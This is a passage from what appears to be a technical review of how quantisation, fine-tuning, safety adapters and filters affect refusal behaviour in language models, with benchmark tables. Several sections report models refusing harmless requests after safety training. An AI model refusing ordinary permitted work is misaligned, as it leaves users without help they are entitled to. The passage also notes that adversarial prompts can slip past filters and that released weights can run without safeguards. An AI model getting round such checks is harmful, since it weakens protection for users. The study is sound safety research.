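The loss correctly ranks the chat model's behaviour above a partial return to the base, but it ranks the more cautious model higher still. Wee and colleagues incorrectly argue in an appendix that, with α at 1 and all tokens included, the loss is lowest when the quantised model exactly matches the chat model. The loss keeps falling as the probability of "Sure" approaches zero, because the base model uses that token more often than the chat model does. In practice, the transformations can change the model only so much, and limiting the second term to 500 tokens helped keep training stable. Without that limit, perplexity rose above 69,000 when α was 1, compared with 8.43 for CAQ. Even so, this loss can favour overcaution, as Q-realign's can.

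Wee and colleagues measured safety mainly with SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better. They built CAQ on a quantisation method called OSTQuant.

| Model | Chat model, 16 bits | OSTQuant, 4 bits | CAQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 57.1% | 57.8% |
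| Qwen2-7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

CAQ recovered about half the loss on Llama-3.1. Its average on 11 general tasks was 65.54%, slightly above OSTQuant's 65.32%. The gains on the other three models were less than one point, close to what sampling error could produce. The Llama-3.1 result may also be optimistic, because the chosen values of α and of the token limit both gave the highest SafetyBench score among those tried. More than a third of the total gain across the benchmark's seven categories came from privacy and property, which rose from 50.0% to 58.4%.

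SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe option, but a model that can do so may still comply with a harmful request. Wee and colleagues also tested AdvBench requests on only one model, Qwen2-7B, and CAQ did best there too. The study's clearest result is that ordinary quality measures are a poor guide to safety. Four 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1 that differed only in the loss used to make them had perplexities between 8.28 and 8.41, and the CAQ version had both the highest perplexity and the highest safety score.

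CAQ needs no harmful prompts, since it calibrates on 128 samples of ordinary text from WikiText-2. But it does need the pretrained base model, as Safe LoRA does and Q-realign does not. It also works from the model's final output, so it can't save memory by optimising each layer separately, as Q-realign does. If a team fine-tunes a chat model and then uses the result as CAQ's target, CAQ would preserve any safety damage along with the new skill. Wee and colleagues have not yet tested CAQ with weight-only quantisation, which AWQ and most GGUF files use.

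### Keeping some weights at 16 bits

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* takes a simpler approach and, like the AWQ version of Q-resafe, leaves the most safety-critical weights unquantised. It scores each weight by

safety score = importance for safety − β × importance for general ability

A weight's importance is the average squared gradient of a loss with respect to that weight. It is high when small changes to the weight strongly affect the model's output. The method calculates importance for safety using AdvBench and general importance using Dolly. It then subtracts general importance from safety importance, with β setting the balance between them, so a weight that matters equally for both gets little or no special protection. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and stores the rest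 at 4 bits.

The protected weights make the file larger. The scoring needs a gradient for every weight, so a team with a 24 GB card would have to process a 7-billion-parameter model in parts. The team should also test the result on something other than AdvBench, because AdvBench was already used to help choose the protected weights.

The study found that quantisation damaged safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. Tan and colleagues calibrated and tested Q-realign on English datasets, so a team that serves users in other languages also needs refusal tests in those languages.

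## Safety as a separate adapter or filter

A team can keep safety in separate weights from its task training, either as a second adapter trained on refusals or as a small filter model that checks prompts and answers. The repairs described so far instead alter the task-trained weights or change how the software rounds them. Safety adapters have restored refusals in several 16-bit models with little loss of accuracy, but there is little evidence about how they behave alongside a task adapter on a quantised base. Filters avoid this uncertainty because they are separate models, though the smallest ones miss some harmful requests and block a fair number of harmless ones.

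### The safety tax

Safety training can cost a model some of its other abilities. The problem is severe in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave this loss its name. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as a simple difference:

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after

If the score rises, there is no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for a loss in any general ability, such as programming or conversation.

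Huang and colleagues updated every weight of s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples. They compared two datasets: DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a short fixed thought and a refusal, and SafeChain, which has long chains of reasoning. The reasoning score below averages two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

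| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model (Qwen-32B-instruct) | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.9 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7.1 points but left the model nearly twice as harmful as that chat model. Safety training can also reduce reasoning ability without making a model safer. After SafeChain training, LIMO32B, another reasoning model, lost eight points on GPQA, and its harmful score rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

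Part of the tax may be needless refusal rather than lost ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, note that models fully fine-tuned on DirectRefusal often refuse ordinary programming tasks. Some test software hides this by writing the opening words of the model's answer, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that feature from their tests.

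### Training refusals with a rank-1 adapter

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same DirectRefusal data but trained a LoRA adapter instead of updating every weight. They tested three reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger R1 model, two based on Qwen (7 and 14 billion parameters) and one based on Llama (8 billion). The standard adapter had rank 1 and covered only the MLP layers, the parts of each block that process each token separately. For the Llama model, this adapter has about 1.8 million parameters and takes up 3.5 MB at 16 bits.

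The safety tests used the 310 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and a second set from BeaverTails, with Llama Guard 3-8B as the judge. The reasoning tests used AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA and two programming benchmarks, with accuracy averaged over eight answers per question. The plotted scores show that the models became about as safe with LoRA as with full training, while their reasoning stayed close to the original. The 14B model lost a little on programming and the 8B model on AIME, whereas the 7B model improved slightly across the tasks. All the harmful requests were direct, so the results don't cover jailbreak prompts.

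The proposed explanation is that refusal needs a change in only a few directions of the weight space, whereas full training disturbs many. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this with the stable rank, which roughly counts the directions that matter in a matrix. It is the sum of the matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In the 14B model, the change from full training had a stable rank of 40 to 100 in most layers, compared with exactly 1 for a rank-1 adapter.

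They also analysed a simple linear model in which the original skill and the new task use separate input directions. Full training erases the skill completely. An adapter of rank r on a task that needs only r₀ directions has r − r₀ to spare, and these can do damage up to

loss of skill ≤ C × (r − r₀) / d

C is the error once the skill is gone, and d is the stable rank of the weights that hold the skill. The formula leaves out a small remainder. If refusal needs one direction and the adapter has rank 8, the limit is 6% of C when d is 118.5 and 45% when d is 15.5. Complex skills such as reasoning presumably use many directions, so they should survive better than simple ones. But the analysis assumes that the skill and the new task are separate, so it can't show that reasoning and refusal are separate in a real model.

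One experiment seems to support the prediction about simple skills. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that following instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning does. But Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct is also much smaller than the other three models, and larger chat models have given better results.

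### Safety adapters on chat models

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, using no general-purpose data. The attack success rates below are for WildJailbreak's disguised requests.

| Model | Weights trained | Attack success rate | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
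| Qwen2.5-7B | All | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.80% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B | All | 0.00% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 7.15% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

Full training gave the lowest attack rates but badly damaged two of the models. The Llama model scored 9.3% on MMLU, far worse than guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found frequent refusals of harmless instructions. The LoRA models kept nearly all their accuracy, though Mistral lost 3.4 MMLU points.

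In most layers, LoRA changed the weights more than full training did, so smaller changes do not explain the adapters' success. This is further evidence that the distance the weights move is a poor guide to the damage. Mou and colleagues argue that the direction of the change matters instead. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each weight change with those of the original matrix. The largest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training.

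The low figure for LoRA is less informative than it looks. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical similarity of 1/√4096, or 0.016, so even random changes would look nearly orthogonal. The original matrix also responds to far more than eight directions. The activations are better evidence, because on harmless prompts LoRA shifted them less than full training did, and on jailbreaks it shifted them more.

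Mou and colleagues call the adapter a "plug-and-play" patch. They tested this by adding new types of jailbreak to the training in three rounds, which lowered Llama's attack rate from 18.3% to 1.5% and its MMLU score by less than a point. They did not combine the patch with a task adapter, which a team fine-tuning its own model would need to do.

### Adding a safety adapter to a task adapter

With a task adapter (t) and a safety adapter (s) on the same weight matrix, the result is

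W′ = W + a × BₜAₜ + b × BₛAₛ

where a and b set the strength of each adapter. The software has to add the two products, or equivalently stack the matrices into one adapter of higher rank. If it adds the B matrices together and the A matrices together first, the result also contains BₜAₛ and BₛAₜ, two mixtures that neither training run produced.

Even when the sum is correct, the effects on the model's behaviour need not add up, because later steps in the network are nonlinear. Suppose a later step outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 2, and the input starts at 1. The task adapter alone raises the input by 1.5, so the step outputs 0.5. The safety adapter alone raises it by 1, so the step outputs 0. Together they raise it to 3.5, so the step outputs 1.5, three times the sum of the separate effects. A safety adapter trained on the original model was also not trained to correct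 the changes that the task adapter makes.

In *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025) combined two adapters in a weighted sum, giving the safety adapter a weight of λ and the task adapter 1 − λ. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, loaded in 8 bits on a single T4, a modest data-centre GPU.

| Safety weight λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
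| Harmfulness rate | 44.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 32.9% | 2.0% |

The first 0.1 of safety weight made almost no difference and the last 0.1 removed 31 points, so a team can't predict the effect of one setting from another. At 0.4 the model also refused more harmless questions that sounded dangerous. The task consisted of 30 prompts in the identity-shifting style of Qi and colleagues, which train obedience more than any useful skill. GPT-4, the judge, also marked some refusals as harmful because they opened with the phrase declaring obedience, so some of the fall may reflect the loss of that phrase.

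Results were steadier on more realistic tasks. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) built one safety adapter for each of five models and reused it on versions fine-tuned for four classification and reading tasks. To make each adapter, they damaged a copy of the model with 320 harmful examples, then trained the adapter on that copy to imitate the original. For each new task, they adjusted only one strength setting per layer, using 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples.

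The average attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 28.4%, below the 32.2% of the original models, and task accuracy stayed at about 90%. The gain was much smaller on Llama-3-8B, at 4.4 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the two adapters with every strength set to 1 lowered the rate on BeaverTails from 49.6% to about 36%, and adjusting the strengths lowered it only slightly further, to 34.6%. So the adapters can work together reasonably well without adjusting their strengths. The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge, though. Of 2,400 answers from the fine-tuned Qwen models, Qwen3.5-Flash classified only 80 as harmful before the repair and 11 after.

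In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing the overlap between the adapters helps. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 90% grade-school mathematics and 10% harmful, and averaged the task adapter with a safety adapter. In a second version, they first weakened the part of the safety adapter that used the same output directions as the task adapter. They did this for an ordinary task adapter and for one trained with protection against harmful examples.

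| Task adapter | Safety adapter | Harmful score | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary | Plain average | 9.6% | 67.3% |
| Ordinary | Average, overlap reduced | 21.8% | 56.6% |
| Protected | None | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| Protected | Plain average | 4.7% | 74.0% |
| Protected | Average, overlap reduced | 8.4% | 77.5% |

Reducing the overlap improved accuracy for the protected adapter but made both measures much worse for the ordinary one, the kind most teams have. Ham and colleagues suggest that an ordinary adapter has already learned harmful behaviour, so the procedure preserves that behaviour along with the task. The plain average is the better choice for an ordinary adapter.

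Averaging also halves the task adapter. As in the Safe LoRA tests, neither this study nor the one by Gudipudi and colleagues reports a control with the weakened task adapter alone.

### The untested 4-bit case

None of these studies tested a safety adapter and a task adapter together on a 4-bit base. The 8-bit test by Gudipudi and colleagues comes closest.

An adapter trained at one precision may work less well at another. *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization* (2025) compared one adapter shared across settings from 2.5 to 4 bits with adapters trained separately for each. The shared adapter was much less accurate at classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The test used RoBERTa-Large, a small older model, and did not measure refusals, but the result is still a reason to train the safety adapter on the same 4-bit base the team will serve. Merging both adapters and then quantising also risks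 losing their smaller changes to rounding.

Keeping the adapters separate avoids that rounding and lets the software vary the strength of the safety adapter. In *CLEAR* (2026), a small gate reads each prompt and computes a strength g, and the layer then computes

Wx + g × BₛAₛx

The gate is meant to keep g low for harmless prompts, so that they pass through almost the original model. Gating requires an extra pass over every prompt and is impossible once the adapter has been merged.

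A team can test the combination on its own 4-bit base by comparing five versions: the base alone, each adapter alone, both together, and the task adapter at the reduced strength it has in the combination. The last version shows how much of the improvement comes from weakening the task adapter. The team needs to run every version on the task test, the refusal test and a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

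### A filter in 440 MB

A filter is a separate model, so fine-tuning or quantising the main model can't damage its weights. Meta's Llama Guard models, which served as judges in several of the studies above, are filters of this kind. They can check the user's prompt alone or the prompt and the answer together.

Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, describe a version of the Llama Guard filter small enough to run on a phone. They started from Llama 3.2 1B, removed 4 of its 16 layers and part of the rest, then used quantisation-aware training to reduce most of the weights to 4 bits. They also cut the output layer from about 128,000 possible tokens to the 20 that the filter needs for its verdicts. To recover some of the lost accuracy, they used Llama Guard 3-8B as a teacher. The resulting model takes up about 440 MB.

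The next table gives each filter's F1 score and false-alarm rate. F1 combines the share of harmful cases the filter catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The false-alarm rate is the percentage of safe cases that the filter labels unsafe.

| Language | 8B, 16-bit | 1B, 16-bit | 1B-INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939, 4.0% | 0.899, 9.0% | 0.904, 8.4% |
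| French | 0.943, 3.6% | 0.939, 1.2% | 0.873, 7.2% |
| German | 0.877, 3.2% | 0.851, 6.0% | 0.847, 13.5% |
| Spanish | 0.875, 2.3% | 0.840, 8.4% | 0.855, 8.4% |
| Hindi | 0.871, 5.0% | 0.815, 8.8% | 0.782, 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.890, 3.4% | 0.819, 9.9% | 0.825, 13.0% |

The compressed filter is as good as the 16-bit model of the same family in English, but does worse in other languages. Fedorov and colleagues state that it matches or beats the 16-bit 1B model's F1 in five of eight other languages, though their own results show only four. Its false-alarm rate is no better than the 16-bit model's in any of the eight, and is more than twice as high in German.

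F1 does not directly show how many harmful cases a filter misses. If the test contains equal numbers of harmful and safe cases, and f is the false-alarm rate, then

share caught = F1 × (1 + f) / (2 − F1)

On that assumption, the compressed filter misses about 11% of harmful cases in English and 29% in Hindi. False alarms may be the bigger nuisance. If 10 of 1,000 English conversations are harmful, the filter catches about 9 and wrongly flags 83 of the other 990, so about nine in ten warnings are false. The real share could be higher or lower, because Meta's internal test set may not resemble a team's traffic.

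The paper dates from November 2024, so a team should look for newer filters before adopting this one. The team can compare filters on its own prompts, in its users' languages, and count missed harms and false alarms separately.

### What a filter adds to the memory budget

A 7-billion-parameter model with the dimensions of Llama-2-7B needs 3.9 GB at 4 bits, including scaling constants. Its key-value cache takes about 0.52 MB per token, or 2.1 GB for a 4,096-token conversation. The table adds each filter and its own cache to these figures, for a conversation of the same length.

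| Filter | Filter and cache | Total | Left on an 8 GB card | Left on a 24 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.1 GB | 1.9 GB | 17.9 GB |
| 1B-INT4 | 0.5 GB | 6.6 GB | 1.4 GB | 17.4 GB |
| 1B, 16-bit | 3.1 GB | 9.2 GB | Does not fit | 14.8 GB |
| 8B, 16-bit | 16.5 GB | 22.6 GB | Does not fit | 1.4 GB |

The software's working memory has to go in what remains, so the 8B filter is a tight fit even on the larger card. Serving several users at once would need more cache and could rule out the 8B filter. Meta prepared the compressed filter for phone processors, so a team could also run it on the server's CPU and use no GPU memory.

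On a Motorola Razr phone, the filter produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and then at least 30 tokens per second. A verdict is only a few tokens long, so most of the delay comes from reading the conversation. Checking both the prompt and the answer means two such delays. The team must either hold back the answer until the second check finishes or let users see text the filter has not yet approved.

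### What a filter can't stop

Some categories of harm depend on facts that a small model may not know. Fedorov and colleagues name defamation, intellectual property and elections, and recommend more complex systems where these matter. They also warn that adversarial prompts may get past the filter. Filters can also fail on unusual output, as when Llama Guard labelled the one-letter answers unsafe. A team with a multiple-choice model should therefore test the filter on that model's normal answers before letting the filter block anything.

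A filter protects only a service that the team runs itself. Anyone who has the main model's weights can run the model without the filter, a safety prompt or a separate safety adapter. Merging the safety adapter into the weights before release makes it harder to remove, but further fine-tuning can still weaken the refusals it restored.

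## Fifty-one quantised checkpoints tested for quality and safety

A team that adds a safety adapter or a filter still has to quantise its main model, and the usual check is whether the quantised model's answers are still good. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that passing this check doesn't show that a model is safe, because nine of 45 quantised versions kept their quality scores while refusing far fewer harmful requests. The study also found AWQ and GPTQ much riskier than the common GGUF formats, but this result is less certain because the formats ran in different software and later tests found smaller, less consistent differences.

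### Six models in up to nine formats

Each of the 51 rows is one model in one format. The models are Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. The GGUF versions range from 16-bit through Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M and Q3_K_S to Q2_K. The digit after the Q is the approximate number of bits per weight. All six models also have a 4-bit GPTQ version, and five have a 4-bit AWQ version. One row per model is its baseline, which leaves 45 comparisons. The row counts imply that two models had no 16-bit row and used Q8_0 as the baseline.

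Every checkpoint received the same 735 quality prompts, on tasks such as summarisation, question answering and programming. The main quality measure, BERTScore, uses a language model to measure how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. The 468 safety prompts consisted of harmful requests from AdvBench, jailbreak prompts, and questions about common misconceptions and social stereotypes.

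Kadadekar first paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways and calculated each pair's correlation separately for each model. Every pair had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. For BERTScore and refusal, for example, the correlation was positive in three models and negative in the other three.

The mixed signs don't show that the relationship between quality and refusal truly reverses from one model to another. If the two were unrelated, six independent models would all show the same sign only 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, of the time, so nearly all 36 pairings would be mixed by chance. The result is therefore consistent with quality scores that carry no information about refusal.

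### The hidden-danger rows

The stronger evidence comes from individual rows. Where refusal falls by at least 10 points, Kadadekar calls a row "hidden-danger" if quality improves or stays within 2 points of the baseline, and "near-hidden-danger" if quality drops by between 2 and 5 points. Nine rows met the first definition and one, Mistral 7B at Q2_K, met the second.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal | Refusals lost |
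|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 | 150 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 | 136 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 | 122 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 | 46 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 | 27 |
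| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 | 25 |

A team that looked only at BERTScore would have approved the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B as an improvement. In their work on CAQ, Wee and colleagues found that perplexity, another quality measure, didn't track safety either. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report the same for compressed key-value caches in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*.

The paper doesn't state how many of the 468 safety prompts test refusal, so the last column of the table is based on an inferred number. That number is almost certainly 220, because every change in the table is a multiple of 1/220 (27/220, for instance, is 12.27%). An appendix mentions 100 prompts per row, which suggests that the 220 are 100 AdvBench requests and 120 jailbreak prompts.

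With that number, a reader can work out confidence intervals. Take Mistral 7B under GPTQ, where refusal fell by d = 27/220 = 0.1227. With b and c again standing for the shares of prompts that changed to compliance and to refusal,

standard error = √((b + c − d²) / 220)

The paper gives only the net change. If no prompt changed in the opposite direction, b is 0.1227, c is zero and the standard error is 2.2 points, so the 95% interval for the fall is 7.9 to 16.6 points. If a further 10% of prompts changed in each direction, the standard error is 3.7 points and the interval is 4.9 to 19.6. Refusal very probably fell, but the true fall could be less than the 10 points that the rule requires. The same applies to the other three rows with falls of 11 to 14 points. For Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, even the widest possible interval is 58 to 78 points.

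### Keyword labels and judge labels

Kadadekar labelled refusals in two ways, with a keyword rule and with a language model judge, Gemma 3 12B. The hidden-danger table appears to use the keyword rule. The changes were smaller under the judge's labels, with no GPTQ version changing by more than 51.4 points, compared with 68.2 in the table, and no Q3_K_S version by more than 8.2. Under those labels, the Q3_K_S row for Llama 3.2 1B would therefore not count as hidden-danger.

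The two methods disagreed most on Mistral 7B, where their refusal rates at Q4_K_M differed by 65 points, or 144 of the 220 answers. A gap that large makes keyword labels poor evidence for the falls of 11 to 16 points in the three Mistral rows. Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137*, from a project that has published technical reports on the same 51 rows, reports a kappa of 0.013 between automated safety classifiers and language-model judges on AdvBench, which is barely better than chance. Kappa can be low because nearly all the answers belong to one class, but the figure is still a reason to prefer the judge's labels.

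As a further check, Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers from the safety tests and agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten rows changed category, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.2-point maximum for Q3_K_S. The check still makes it unlikely that a faulty judge explains the very large falls in Llama 3.2 1B.

### GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ compared

Kadadekar also decided which versions to reject for deployment, using both sets of labels.

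| Format | Versions compared | Hidden or near-hidden danger | Rejected | Largest change in refusal (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 3 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 points |

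The AWQ and GPTQ rejections appear to be the seven hidden-danger rows plus both versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose quality collapsed along with its refusals. A quality test would have caught the two Qwen2.5 1.5B versions. Only Qwen2.5 7B seems to have passed in both formats. The single Q4_K_M rejection is harder to explain, since no Q4_K_M row was hidden-danger. It may be the Mistral version on which the labels disagreed.

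The formats ran in different software, which may explain some of the differences between them. The GGUF versions ran in llama.cpp through Ollama, and the AWQ and GPTQ versions ran in AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) lists the AWQ and GPTQ runs as later additions to an older GGUF dataset. Each model has only one baseline, apparently from the GGUF series, so the AWQ and GPTQ figures mix the effect of rounding with any difference in how the software formats prompts. If one program added the markers that put a model in chat mode and another left them out, refusals could fall sharply without any rounding. If the differences do come from the formats themselves, Q4_K_M would be a better choice of 4-bit file than AWQ or GPTQ.

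The BERTScore results for Llama 3.2 1B make this a serious possibility. Rounding seldom improves a model's answers, yet AWQ and GPTQ raised the score by almost the same amount (8.3 and 8.5 points), even though they round in quite different ways. A cause common to both, such as prompt format or answer length, would explain the gains better than rounding would. Running the refusal test on the 16-bit model in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ versions would settle the question.

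### A controlled test of the rounding error

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, removed this problem by sending identical tokens to both programs. At 16 bits, the two programs' results didn't differ significantly. The table shows how much the share of harmful or compliant answers changed from the 16-bit level for two of the study's three models. Qwen2.5-3B was tested on 562 harmful requests under conditions that make refusal harder, and Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts.

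| 4-bit version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding in groups of 64 | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| AWQ | +4.8 points | +1.0 point |
| GPTQ | Build failed | −5.2 points |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 points | +2.5 points |

Simple rounding made Qwen more harmful and Llama less compliant. Q4_K_M caused no significant change in either model, which agrees with Kadadekar, but the AWQ and GPTQ results differ from Kadadekar's. In the 51-row study, Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by more than 20 points under both methods, whereas here AWQ left it unchanged and GPTQ made the model comply less often. The studies used different prompts and different AWQ and GPTQ software, so neither result refutes the other. Together they suggest that the outcome depends more on the particular build than on the format's name.

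Kaya then tested whether the size of the rounding error or its exact pattern caused these changes. If W is an original weight matrix and E the error from simple rounding, a modified model has the weights

W + aE

Setting a to 1 reproduces the 4-bit model, −1 reverses every rounding error, and ½ or 2 halves or doubles it. The change in behaviour was almost proportional to a, at +4.6 points per unit for Qwen and −7.2 for Llama. Six random errors of the same size as E had average effects of only +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, so the exact pattern of the errors determines which way a model shifts. Merging an adapter changes the weights and therefore their rounding errors, so a format that was safe for the original model may not be safe for a fine-tuned one.

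The test is also evidence against relying on quality scores. Half the rounding error barely changed Llama's predictions on ordinary text, equivalent to a rise of about 0.5% in perplexity, but it cut compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points. The full error in the 4-bit model also raised refusals of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak by 5.7 points, so the lower compliance did not mean the model was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

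Other studies also found smaller or mixed effects. Kaya cites audits, including Prasad and Pal's factorial study, that found either little change at 4 bits or, in some models, more refusals. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, AWQ and GPTQ changed the HEx-PHI rate of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by no more than 2.3 points. On this evidence, Q4_K_M is a reasonable first choice at 4 bits. AWQ and GPTQ are still worth considering but need more careful testing.

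### An index built from refusal wording

Kadadekar also looked for a quick way to decide which versions need a full safety test. The proposed Refusal Template Stability Index measures how much the wording of a model's refusals changes after quantisation, using four features:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings divided by the number of refusals
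- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when refusals are spread evenly over many openings
- the average length of a refusal

The software takes the size of each change from the baseline, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 across the study's rows, and calculates a weighted sum of the four results. Features that correlated more strongly with the loss of refusals get more weight. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, the rate of different openings rose by 40.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Its index was 0.43, in the high-risk band, which starts at 0.40.

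With a cut-off of 0.10, the index flagged all ten dangerous rows for further testing and put 23 of the 45 rows in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar had used the same 45 rows to set the weights, scales and cut-off. A second check left out one row at a time, recalculated the weights and scales from the rest, and again flagged all ten. It kept the same features and cut-off, though, and the remaining rows still included other versions of the same model. Leaving out a whole model at a time would have been a stronger test. The paper's lower confidence limit of 72% for the detection rate is too optimistic because it was calculated as if the ten rows were a fresh sample.

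A much simpler rule, testing every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K version without using the index, does just as well on these data. It also catches all ten rows and leaves 22 in the low-risk group. This rule, too, was chosen after seeing the results, but it shows that the index adds little.

The index also saves little work. To calculate it, a team has to send the model harmful requests and pick out the refusals, and at that point the team could just count them. One of the index's features, the number of different openings divided by the number of refusals, already partly reflects that count. If a model uses 20 different openings in 200 refusals, the rate is 10%. If it then refuses only 50 times but still uses 20 openings, the rate rises to 40%, although its wording is no more varied than before.

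### Why internal probes did worse

Measurements of the models' internal workings could in principle reveal danger without the need to label harmful answers. Kadadekar tried four such measurements on the AWQ and GPTQ versions, and none separated the dangerous rows from the others.

The first probe measured uncertainty about the first token of an answer. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* says it failed because AWQ raised this uncertainty and GPTQ lowered it, yet both produced hidden-danger rows. A second probe measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration had almost no relationship with danger.

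The third probe compared the refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that earlier research has linked to refusing, before and after quantisation. The cosine similarity between the two stayed above 0.97 in every version, including those that had lost most of their refusals. A prompt can activate an unchanged direction less strongly, so Kaya also measured the activation strength. The rounding error shifted this strength as expected in both models, but similar shifts appeared in versions whose behaviour hadn't changed.

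For the last probe, Kadadekar picked out the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Quantisation disturbed them 1.39 times as much as other neurons, but in safe and dangerous versions alike. All four comparisons used only seven dangerous versions and four others, so they could have missed a moderately useful signal.

### The limits of the 51 rows

The study has one author, uses no human labels, and tests no model larger than about 7 billion parameters. Its results cover only single-turn prompts in English. Each model has at most one AWQ and one GPTQ version, and a version built with different calibration text might behave differently.

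None of the 51 versions had task-specific fine-tuning, which is the most important gap for a team adapting a model. A fine-tuned model may already refuse less firmly, so rounding might do more damage, or it might add little because the damage is already done. Testing for this takes little compute. Generating the study's 48,603 answers took about 35 GPU-hours, so 468 safety answers take about 20 minutes on average. The four smaller models ran on a laptop GPU with 12 GB of memory.

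### Refusals and broken text in Qwen3

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) also measured both ordinary abilities and safety on the same quantised models. It tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. The first two columns show usefulness, so higher is better, and the last two show compliance with requests the model should decline.

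| Version | Explicit instructions | Real users' requests | Deceptive requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 83.3% | 66.0% | 42.7% | 14.7% |
| 8-bit integers | 80.3% | 62.7% | 47.0% | 13.3% |
| AWQ | 77.7% | 62.3% | 45.3% | 11.0% |
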